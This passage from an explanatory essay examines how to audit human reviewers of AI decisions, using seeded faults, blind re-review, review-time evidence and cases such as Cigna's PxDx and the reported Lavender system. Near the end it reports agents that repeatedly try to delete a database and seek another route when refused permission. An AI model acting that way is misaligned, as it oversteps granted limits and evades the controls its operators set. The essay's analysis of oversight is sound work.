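where *r* is the override rate, *j* is the share of overrides that were justified and *p* is the share of all items that are faulty. For the careful clerk, this gives 0.0492 × 0.61 / 0.04, or 75%. For the careless clerk, it gives 5%.

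Measuring the error rate precisely takes a lot of time. If an auditor spent 100 hours redoing 500 decisions and found 20 faults, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 2.6% to 6.1%. The careful clerk could then be catching anywhere from about half of the faults to all of them.

Even a rough error rate puts an upper limit on the share of faults a reviewer catches, which can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate (*r* / *p*). If staff override 0.5% of decisions and the AI system gets 4% wrong, they catch at most one fault in eight. Ghanem applies this to people who never override a machine with a known error rate, arguing that they aren't reviewing, whatever the official process is. This is fair only if they have seen enough faults, since even a good reviewer may find nothing to reject in a small batch.

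An organisation can inflate its override rate by counting spelling corrections, and it can make its reviewers look better by choosing which decisions the auditor sees. The auditor should therefore draw the samples and decide in advance what counts as a fault.

### Seeded faults

Planting known faults among the real items measures the catch rate more directly. Airports have done this for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a US system that projected images of guns, knives, bombs and similar items, from a library of nearly 2,400, onto X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. If the screener missed one, the system stopped the conveyor belt, notified the screener that the threat was fictional and instructed them to search the bag.

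Airports now typically plant threat images in the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener checks the scan again without the planted image, in case the bag also contains a real threat. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose score falls below a threshold.

Screeners' scores on planted images seem to reflect their ability to detect real threats. In the 2025 paper *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and found that the scores predicted how screeners did in those tests. An earlier study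 found a correlation of 0.31 in one analysis and none in another set of data.

It takes many planted items to judge one person. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested. If a test with reliability *r*₁ becomes *k* times as long, its reliability becomes

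*r*₂ = *k* × *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁).

By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 images, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. Someone who reviews 35 documents a day, 3% of them planted, would see about one planted document a day and need roughly five months to see 100 planted ones.

It is easier to test a whole team. If reviewers find 38 of 50 seeded faults, their catch rate is 76%. One common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

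(*ĉ* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*ĉ*(1 − *ĉ*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *ĉ* is the measured catch rate, *n* is the number of seeded faults and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 38 out of 50, it runs from about 63% to 86%. Finding 152 out of 200 would narrow it to about 70% to 81%.

An average can also hide large differences between reviewers. If ten reviewers saw five faults each, they could find 38 of the 50 with seven people finding all five, one finding three and two finding none. For this reason, TinyFish, an AI company, recommends tracking each reviewer over time. It also recommends seeding faults continuously, because a single exercise measures how people perform when they know someone is watching.

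Planting faults continuously also helps because people miss more faults when faults are rare. An auditor who plants many faults in a single week may therefore measure a higher catch rate than reviewers achieve during the rest of the year.

### How seeding can mislead

Planted faults have to look like real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from their own airport. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for a bag. The screeners were looking for flaws in this study, so they might notice fewer at work. But a screener who learned to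 spot the flaws could score well without getting better at finding real threats.

The office equivalent would be a planted error in a different font or a customer whose name appears nowhere else. The best source of realistic faults is the AI system's own past mistakes, which an auditor can copy into similar new cases. This also avoids testing reviewers on faults that are easier to catch than the system's own. If the reviewer and the system both tend to fail on hard cases, the reviewer may catch most planted errors but miss more of the system's.

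A test can also fail to distinguish better reviewers from worse ones if the planted faults are too easy to find. An earlier airport study found that scores for cabin baggage were unreliable, possibly because nearly everyone did well. At the airport where Riz à Porta and colleagues did their study, screeners already found 88% of the planted images.

The usual version of the airport method records only whether screeners notice planted threats, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%. Ghanem recommends adding matched items without faults so the auditor can also measure the false-rejection rate. He would keep the test items secret and change them regularly, since anyone who learns them can prepare for them.

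Preparing 50 realistic faults might take a week or two, and each one needs a safeguard to stop it from taking effect. If a clerk approves a planted error in a hardship application, the water company must correct it before any customer loses a discount. Somebody also has to collect the results. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), charts the percentage of airports that hadn't reported their planted-image data between 2009 and 2014.

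Covert tests need less cooperation from the organisation. Much like a mystery shopper, a regulator could send the water company invented hardship applications with known correct answers. The regulator can't choose the AI system's mistakes, so it would need to send enough difficult applications for the system to get some wrong. The tests can be flawed too. According to another GAO report, the US airport security agency found deficiencies in its own covert testing in 2015, two years before government inspectors used covert tests to find deficiencies in screeners' performance.

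### Judgements recorded in advance

An auditor can ask reviewers to record a verdict before they see the AI system's answer. In experiments, this had mixed effects on how many errors people caught. Even if it doesn't improve anyone's work, it is useful for an audit because it shows what happens when the reviewer and the system disagree.

Suppose a reviewer's own verdict differs from the AI's in 30 of 200 cases, and a panel of experts finds that the AI was wrong in 12 of those 30 and the reviewer in 18. If the reviewer kept the original verdict in most of the 12 and gave it up in most of the 18, the review added something. If the reviewer deferred to the AI in all 30, they let through 12 errors they had the skill to catch. More training wouldn't help much, but giving the reviewer more confidence or better reasons to object might. In that case, a log of final decisions would show only that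 the reviewer had agreed with the AI 200 times.

TinyFish gives the example of Paige Prostate, an AI tool for examining tissue samples. The pathologist records "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer" before seeing the tool's finding. For the tool's US authorisation, pathologists had to enter this first classification in an electronic form, so they couldn't quietly change it later.

The main drawback is that reviewers have to do each case unaided, which can remove the time saved by using AI. An auditor can limit the extra work by using a random sample and having the panel examine only the disagreements. But the panel will then miss cases where the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake.

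Reviewers can defeat the test by choosing "defer" every time or by running the AI in another window. A system that withholds its answer until it has locked the reviewer's verdict makes this harder. The method also suits short answers better than long documents. A reviewer couldn't first write their own version of the water company's 30-page report, but could record an estimate of the failure rate and a list of the risks the report should cover.

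### A blind second review

In a blind second review, another person examines a random sample of the reviewed items without knowing what the original reviewer decided. Ideally, they also work from the evidence without seeing the AI's answer.

The overlap between the two reviews gives an estimate of the original reviewer's catch rate. If the second reviewer finds 32 faults in 1,000 items and the original reviewer had caught 24 of them, that rate is about 75%. The second reviewer doesn't have to find every fault, but the estimate assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. If some faults are hard for everyone, both will miss them and the estimate will be too high.

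This sample would take 200 hours at 12 minutes an item, and the 95% interval would still run from about 58% to 87%. Fifty seeded faults give slightly better precision for less work, but a second review uses real faults, including kinds that nobody thought to plant.

The second reviewer should come from outside the team and have no way to look up the earlier decision, because a friendly colleague or a note on the file saying "approved" can make the test worthless. If both reviewers rely on the same AI summary of the evidence, their agreement means little.

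Ghanem predicts that when there are many items, checking a sample afterwards will catch more faults than asking someone to approve every item. He presents this as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute by showing that people's catch rate does not fall as the volume grows.

### Asking reviewers to explain approvals

A reviewer who has checked a piece of work can usually say what they checked. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that people who use AI for high-stakes decisions justify each one in their own words. An auditor can go further by picking recent approvals without warning and asking what evidence the reviewer opened, what they compared it with and what would have made them reject the work.

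Maria could have immediately answered "How many months did the pump logs cover?", but Daniel would have struggled. An auditor could ask questions like this about ten approvals in an afternoon, so this is one of the quicker tests.

Written justifications are easy to game. A reviewer can paste in a standard sentence or ask an AI system to write one, so unannounced questions are better than a form. The auditor should compare the answers with the computer's record of which files the reviewer opened. A good explanation shows that the reviewer understood the case, but not that they would have noticed a fault. Some experts make sound judgements that they find hard to put into words, so a poor explanation is a reason to investigate further, but not proof of a nominal review.

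### What review time can show

An auditor can time the fastest competent person doing the shortest useful check and compare that with actual review times. If opening a customer's file and finding the relevant page takes 30 seconds, someone who approves decisions in five seconds can't be using the file, and the review is nominal. A longer review time doesn't establish that the review is substantive, because the reviewer may be reading the wrong thing or doing something else.

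In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, software used by the US health insurer Cigna. It compares the procedure on a doctor's bill with the patient's diagnosis. When they don't match, it recommends that Cigna refuse to pay, and a company doctor signs the refusal. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

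At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Even if some reviews took longer than average, at most 2% of the claims could have received a full minute each, and at most 0.5% four minutes. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, reported that Cigna's internal dashboards listed four minutes as the time for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Those decisions are more complicated than the refusals, but some of the company's doctors complained that even four minutes was too short.

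Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement on its website, Cigna says that PxDx is simple code-matching software that doesn't use AI or algorithms, and that it covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says the check takes place after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone receiving care. It also says that it pays 94% of these claims automatically and that its medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match.

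The criticism concerns the claims that Cigna refused, so the 94% figure doesn't rebut it. A better defence is that somebody with medical knowledge had already decided which diagnoses justify each test. That person could have judged carefully when setting the rule, but couldn't check whether a particular patient should be an exception. ProPublica describes a patient whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer found that the test had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

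One case doesn't show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. A count of successful appeals wouldn't show it either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. If people with good claims appealed at that rate, the count would miss at least 95% of the mistakes.

In March 2025, a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let some patients pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties by not having a medical director assess whether their care was necessary, according to Courthouse News. But the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) also found that three of the six named patients' claims hadn't gone through PxDx. The court didn't decide whether Cigna had broken the law. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions had violated federal benefits law.

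### Twenty seconds for a military target

The other case is more serious and harder to verify. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds approving each strike, although they knew the system misidentified people in about 10% of cases. Many checked only that the target was a man. One officer, quoted by Common Dreams, described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

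If this account is accurate, the review could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male civilian whose phone records resembled a militant's, even if the reviewer spent ten minutes confirming that he was a man. The list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people at one point. If the 10% error rate applied to all of them, about 3,700 had been wrongly identified.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this description and said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

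That statement mostly concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be partly true. Meyer (2024) points out in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that the officers were unnamed and that Fortune magazine couldn't verify their claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the IDF's systems. An auditor with access could compare the time of each approval with a record of the intelligence the analyst had opened.

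An outsider can learn little from the number of targets alone about the time spent on each. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the US military used an AI-powered program called Maven to help select targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Vision of Humanity (2026) cites official figures of 1,000 targets struck on the first day. If each reviewer worked ten hours, 100 people could have spent an hour of one person's time on each target, while five people could have spent three minutes. According to a panel discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the US commander has said that humans make the final decisions to strike, but that statement doesn't show how they use this authority.

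Review time is easy to fake once people know an auditor is measuring it. A reviewer can leave a page open, and a company can disable the "approve" button for a minute. A record of which evidence the reviewer opened is harder to fake, though a reviewer can open files without reading them.

### Ghanem's conditions and indicators

Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective human review and suggests how to check each one. The final column adds a weakness of each check.

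| Condition | Indicator | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence: the reviewer can do the task without AI | Regular tests of how many seeded faults the reviewer catches unaided | The reviewer may stop using this skill when the AI gives an answer |
| Time: the reviewer has longer than a competent person needs | Median review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue | A slow review can still be nominal |
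| Information: the reviewer can see the evidence, its origin, the AI's uncertainty and the limits on what it may do | Missing fields in the decision records | The reviewer may not look at the evidence |
| Judgement first: the reviewer records a view before seeing the AI's | The share of decisions with such a record, and how often the two disagree | The reviewer may always give way |
| Vigilance: the reviewer sees seeded faults and varying reliability | Catch rate on seeded faults over time, and override rate compared with the AI's error rate | The seeded faults may be too easy |
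| Independence: the reviewer doesn't belong to the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | An independent reviewer may lack skill |
| Power to stop the system in time | How long a stop takes in exercises, and a log of drills | Nobody may notice when a stop is needed |

Ghanem wrote the list for software security and hasn't tested it on working reviewers. An organisation could do well on every row except vigilance and still approve every faulty item, so the rows shouldn't count equally. The list also has no row for whether a rejection changes the outcome. Ofqual's advisers could have passed most of these checks and still had no effect on students' grades.

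### A short audit protocol

A regulator that wanted to audit the clerks who review the water company's hardship decisions could combine these tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Set the terms.** Decide what counts as a fault, which faults matter most and what result would be a pass. Draw every sample independently of the company.
2. **Check the time.** Compare the clerks' review times and the files they opened with the shortest competent check. If the clerks couldn't have looked at the evidence, the review has already failed for any fault that depends on it.
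3. **Follow 50 rejections.** Find out how many were justified and whether the company changed the decision each time.
4. **Question the clerks.** Ask about ten recent approvals without warning, and compare the answers with the files.
5. **Plant 50 faults and 50 matched sound cases.** Spread them over several months, base the faults on the AI system's real mistakes and make sure none can affect a customer.
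6. **Repeat some of the work blind.** Have an outside expert redo a random sample, including approved decisions, to look for kinds of fault that nobody planted.
7. **Publish both rates.** Give the catch rate and the false-rejection rate with their intervals, broken down by type of fault where the numbers allow. Test again after a change to the AI model or a large increase in workload.

If the clerks caught 38 of the 50 planted faults and rejected 1 of the 50 sound cases, the interval would be 63% to 86% for the catch rate and about 0.4% to 10.5% for the false-rejection rate. The regulator could be confident that the clerks' verdicts depended on whether the decisions were sound, at least for the kinds of fault it had planted. If they caught 8 and wrongly rejected 3, the intervals would be about 8% to 29% and 2% to 16%. Because these intervals overlap, the regulator would need to plant more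 cases before deciding whether the review had any content.

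## What is a human signature worth if the review finds few errors?

If the water company's clerks catch only 8 of the 50 planted faults in the audit, the company could try to improve their reviews or stop paying for them. But even a poor check might be worth keeping, because catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a person might play in an automated process. They complain that lawmakers rarely specify which one, which makes it impossible to judge whether the person is doing the job.

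A hypothetical case shows which roles remain when a review is nominal. Ruth, a tenant, applies to her local council for help with her rent. The council pays nothing to people with savings above £16,000. Ruth has £9,000 in one account and sends two monthly statements for it. An AI system treats the statements as two accounts, calculates her savings as £18,000 and drafts a refusal. Tom, a benefits officer, has two minutes for each letter. He confirms that £18,000 is over the limit and signs without opening the statements.

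| Role | What the person is there to do | What remains of it in Tom's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective | Fix wrong facts, bias, or a rule that doesn't suit the case | Nothing, for errors like this one |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | He could process claims by hand during an outage, but wouldn't notice a hidden fault |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | He can only repeat the letter |
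| Dignitary | Treat the applicant as a person | Very little, unless a human presence is enough |
| Accountability | Be someone to hold responsible | His name is on the letter |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | All of it |
| Friction | Slow the system down | All of it |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | All of it |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | All of it, if Ruth can reach him |

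Friction could help people like Ruth. Tom can sign at most 210 letters in a seven-hour day. If a software update introduced the double counting one morning, the system alone might send out thousands of wrong refusals before anyone complained. If Tom had to sign each letter, he wouldn't catch any of the wrong refusals, but far fewer would go out. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could slow high-frequency trading in a similar way, by requiring a person to approve each trade. But a daily cap on letters would limit the damage just as well, for less than Tom's salary.

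The dignitary role has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a human presence in itself makes a decision more humane. In the weak version, the person has to do something for the applicant, such as consider her circumstances or let her contest the result. Tom's signature could satisfy only the strong version, and it is hard to see how he showed Ruth any respect, since he never opened her file.

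A person can explain a decision without having the power to change it, but only if they know how the system reached it. If Tom had known that the £18,000 came from two statements, he could have told Ruth, and she would have spotted the mistake at once.

A nominal signature can even do harm. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI in high-stakes decisions when a person is involved, but only limited evidence that this person reduces the risks. Ruth might assume an officer had checked her savings and decide not to appeal. If she had known from the letter that nobody had checked them, she would have had more reason to check them herself.

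### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and argued that a human operator can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This harms the operator and protects the technology's reputation. Crootof and colleagues add that it also shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system.

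They give the example of the USS John McCain, a US Navy destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, not knowing that this removed some safeguards. The notice on the screen was so small that neither of two helmsmen realised the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system has faced any known consequences, and the Navy decided to install a modified version on its destroyers.

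Tom could end up in a similar position. If the council disciplined him over Ruth's refusal, it would spare the managers who bought the system and gave him two minutes per letter. Making reviewers liable can encourage them to take care, but Tom still couldn't do a 12-minute check in two minutes.

Some operators do share the blame. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said the technology hadn't failed, although he had admitted it was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, which seems right, since the chief chose to use such a poor tool and the vendors sold it. But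 if only one match in 25 was correct, the detective also had good reason to investigate further before an arrest.

Removing the signature can create the opposite problem, where nobody answers for the harm. An article on AIhub attributes this partly to the fact that no single person controlled every step. Making someone more senior responsible doesn't guarantee that they have control either. In a survey by IBM (2026), two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers said they are held accountable for AI systems they don't fully control. They are probably still in a better position than Tom, because they usually have some say in whether to deploy a system.

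### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

People are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In several parts of the US, judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

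A promise of human oversight also makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and avoid blame for them. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers received. When the public raised concerns, the service called the algorithm a mere "second opinion".

Green finds the same evasion in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence. This slightly overstates the contradiction, since a score could legitimately affect one sentence and make no difference to another. But it is fair to complain that the court relied on judges' discretion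 without evidence that they could use it to correct the score's errors.

Green wants institutions to take responsibility before a system goes into use, in two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and provides evidence that the proposed human oversight works.
2. The agency publishes this justification and can't use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

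Ruth's council would have to test its officers on faulty letters first. If officers with two minutes per letter caught hardly any, the council couldn't present their signatures as a safeguard. This is a strong proposal because such a test costs little compared with years of empty review. (Laux's principles for institutional distrust include a similar demand for justification.)

Green's evidence is less decisive for AI-drafted documents than for risk scores, because an officer can find Ruth's savings in her bank statements, but a judge can't look up whether a prediction about a defendant is correct. Reviewers in the experiments on AI errors still missed many mistakes, but an officer with enough time might do better than the judges did.

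Green also argues that if officials wouldn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. But they could keep using it with careful review while developers improve it. The careful clerk in the earlier audit example cut the share of faulty decisions from 4% to about 1%, which would be a useful reduction in the meantime.

A strict version of Green's test could also block a system that helps people. Suppose officers working alone get 8% of claims wrong, and the AI system gets 3% wrong whether or not officers review its work. The review doesn't reduce errors, so the council would fail the test and might keep having officers decide claims alone, with more mistakes.

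### Strengthening the review of each item

The best argument for reviewing each refusal properly is that a mistake costs much more than a check. Suppose the council receives 10,000 applications a year and the AI system recommends refusing 2,000 of them, 200 wrongly, and that each wrong refusal would cost a household £3,000 a year. A 12-minute check by an officer who costs £25 an hour comes to £5, or £10,000 for all the refusals. The council therefore pays about £71 for each wrong refusal it prevents if officers catch 70% of the mistakes, and £250 if they catch only 20%.

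So a review can miss most errors and still be worth its cost. By the earlier formula, this one is worth doing if more than about 0.24% of refusals are wrong, or 0.83% at the lower catch rate. These figures leave out the cost of mistakenly overturning correct refusals.

Michigan provides some evidence that human review can help. Its unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of these automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of the findings a person had reviewed. If the two groups of cases had started out alike, the reviewers must have thrown out at least 94% of the false accusations. But the reviewers may have received stronger cases, and a 44% error rate in fraud accusations is still terrible.

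Some of the support for human review comes from people who want to keep their jobs. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes how American unions and labour advocates see human-in-the-loop laws as vital protection against job losses. Washington State passed one in 2026 that requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. Protecting jobs is legitimate, but a law with that aim could keep Tom employed without giving him time to open Ruth's statements.

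The main doubt about this position is that careful review might not last. The council might start with 12 minutes per refusal and cut it to two when money ran short. Even without cuts, officers would get tired and come to expect the AI system to be right. Green notes that training can reduce automation bias but can't eliminate it.

### Saving people for the most important decisions

In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) argues for fewer human approvals because approval fatigue leaves people liable for a job they can't do well. Under its proposal, people would at first decide only on high-consequence actions, such as financial transactions or changes to valuable data. The organisation would record what the AI agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next. If the record was good, the organisation could move to checking that type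 of task afterwards, and eventually give the agent full autonomy over it. If problems appeared, it could bring human approval back.

The council could apply this by letting the system approve claims automatically and sending only proposed refusals to an officer. Reviewing the refusals at 12 minutes each would take 400 hours a year, compared with 2,000 for all the applications. This would protect Ruth, because she faces a refusal. The council would have to accept more wrong payments, and it would need to count an award that is too small as a partial refusal.

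Somebody still has to judge which decisions are important. Losing about £58 a week might mean eviction for Ruth, but it would barely affect the council's budget.

The records could also mislead the council. Tom agreed with the AI system on every letter, which would look like excellent evidence for giving it more autonomy. The outcomes would be better evidence, but a tenant who wrongly lost her benefit might never contact the council again. The council would need to plant errors in some letters or redo a sample of refusals before relying on the record.

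Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, suggest a narrower role for people, who would review decisions only on appeal. Reviewers would then focus on cases where someone already suspects a mistake. Green objects to relying on a right to appeal, because it leaves people to seek help after the harm has occurred, and many don't know how or can't afford to. If one in ten of the 200 wrongly refused applicants appealed and all of them won, the other 180 would still be refused.

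Dividing the work also changes the people's part of it. Officers who saw only proposed refusals, for example, might gradually forget what an ordinary successful claim looks like. Crootof and colleagues warn lawmakers against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists from the 1950s onwards of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Such lists wrongly imply that each side can take its best tasks and carry on as before.

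### Replacing approval with ownership

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told the technology news site The Register that people who repeatedly approve AI agents' actions do well at first, then do "an okay job, and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (as reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*).

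Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which anyone who deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, even if they don't approve each step. Amazon's logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term "human-in-command" for a related arrangement, in which people determine at a high level how a system works.

For the council, this might mean putting a manager, Priya, in charge of the system. She would require it to identify accounts by number and would test it on claims with several statements. She would also have officers redo a sample of refusals, and would stop the system if they found a serious fault. The account-number requirement could prevent Ruth's mistake in every claim, so the council would not have to rely on a careful officer to catch it each time.

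Sampling would also take less time than checking every refusal. If the double counting affected 1% of refusals, a random sample of 300 would take 60 hours to check and have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected refusal. Priya could then search the earlier refusals for the same fault and correct every affected one. But if the fault affected only Ruth's refusal, the sample would have a 15% chance of including it.

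Accuracy is another reason to remove the approval step. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops, Flows, and Dialogues* argues against putting a person in the loop where this makes a system less accurate, and cites the detection of fake hotel reviews, where AI did substantially better alone. The legal scholar Orly Lobel has proposed banning human involvement in some circumstances. The argument is persuasive for tasks where someone has measured this loss of accuracy. It wouldn't justify removing the council's officers until someone had compared their decisions with the system's.

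Brandwine's argument also fits software better than benefits claims. Engineers quickly notice when an agent takes down a website, but no alert goes off when a council wrongly refuses a claim. Even in software, it is hard to specify what an agent mustn't do. Brandwine described agents that keep trying to delete a database and, when told they lack permission, look for another way to do it. He got better results when he also explained the damage the deletion would cause.

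*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) points out that Amazon sells services for running AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in removing human checkpoints. That doesn't make Brandwine wrong, but Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers after internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted code changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki.

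### Who can explain, change and answer for Ruth's refusal?

The table compares the three positions with what Tom did.

| | Who can explain it? | Who can change it? | Who answers for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom's nominal review | Nobody who has seen the evidence | Tom, but he doesn't know that he should | Tom on paper, though the council set his workload |
| Careful review of each item | The officer who read the statements | The same officer, before the letter goes out | The officer for the check, and the council for the time allowed |
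| People only for refusals | The officer who handled the refusal | The same officer, before the letter goes out | The officer, and whoever decided which cases need one |
| People only on appeal | The appeal officer, once Ruth objects | The appeal officer, after Ruth has lost some money | The council for the first decision, the officer for the appeal |
| Ownership, sampling and halting | Priya, if the system keeps a record of each calculation | Priya, after someone finds the fault | Priya |

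The council could do both. It could use Priya's tests and samples to deal with faults that affect many people, and have officers check each refusal for other errors. The samples and checks would together take about 460 hours a year. If the system improved until only one refusal in 1,000 was wrong, the £5 check would cost more than it saved, and the two positions would conflict more sharply. But if the council dropped the check, the refusals would probably count as solely automated under European or UK law, and the council would owe Ruth the safeguards that apply to such decisions.

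It should also stop putting an officer's name on the letters. A better letter would say that a computer calculated Ruth's savings by adding £9,000 and £9,000 and that nobody has checked the result, and it would give a phone number to call if the result is wrong. Ruth knows how many bank accounts she has, so she could find the mistake faster than Tom or Priya.
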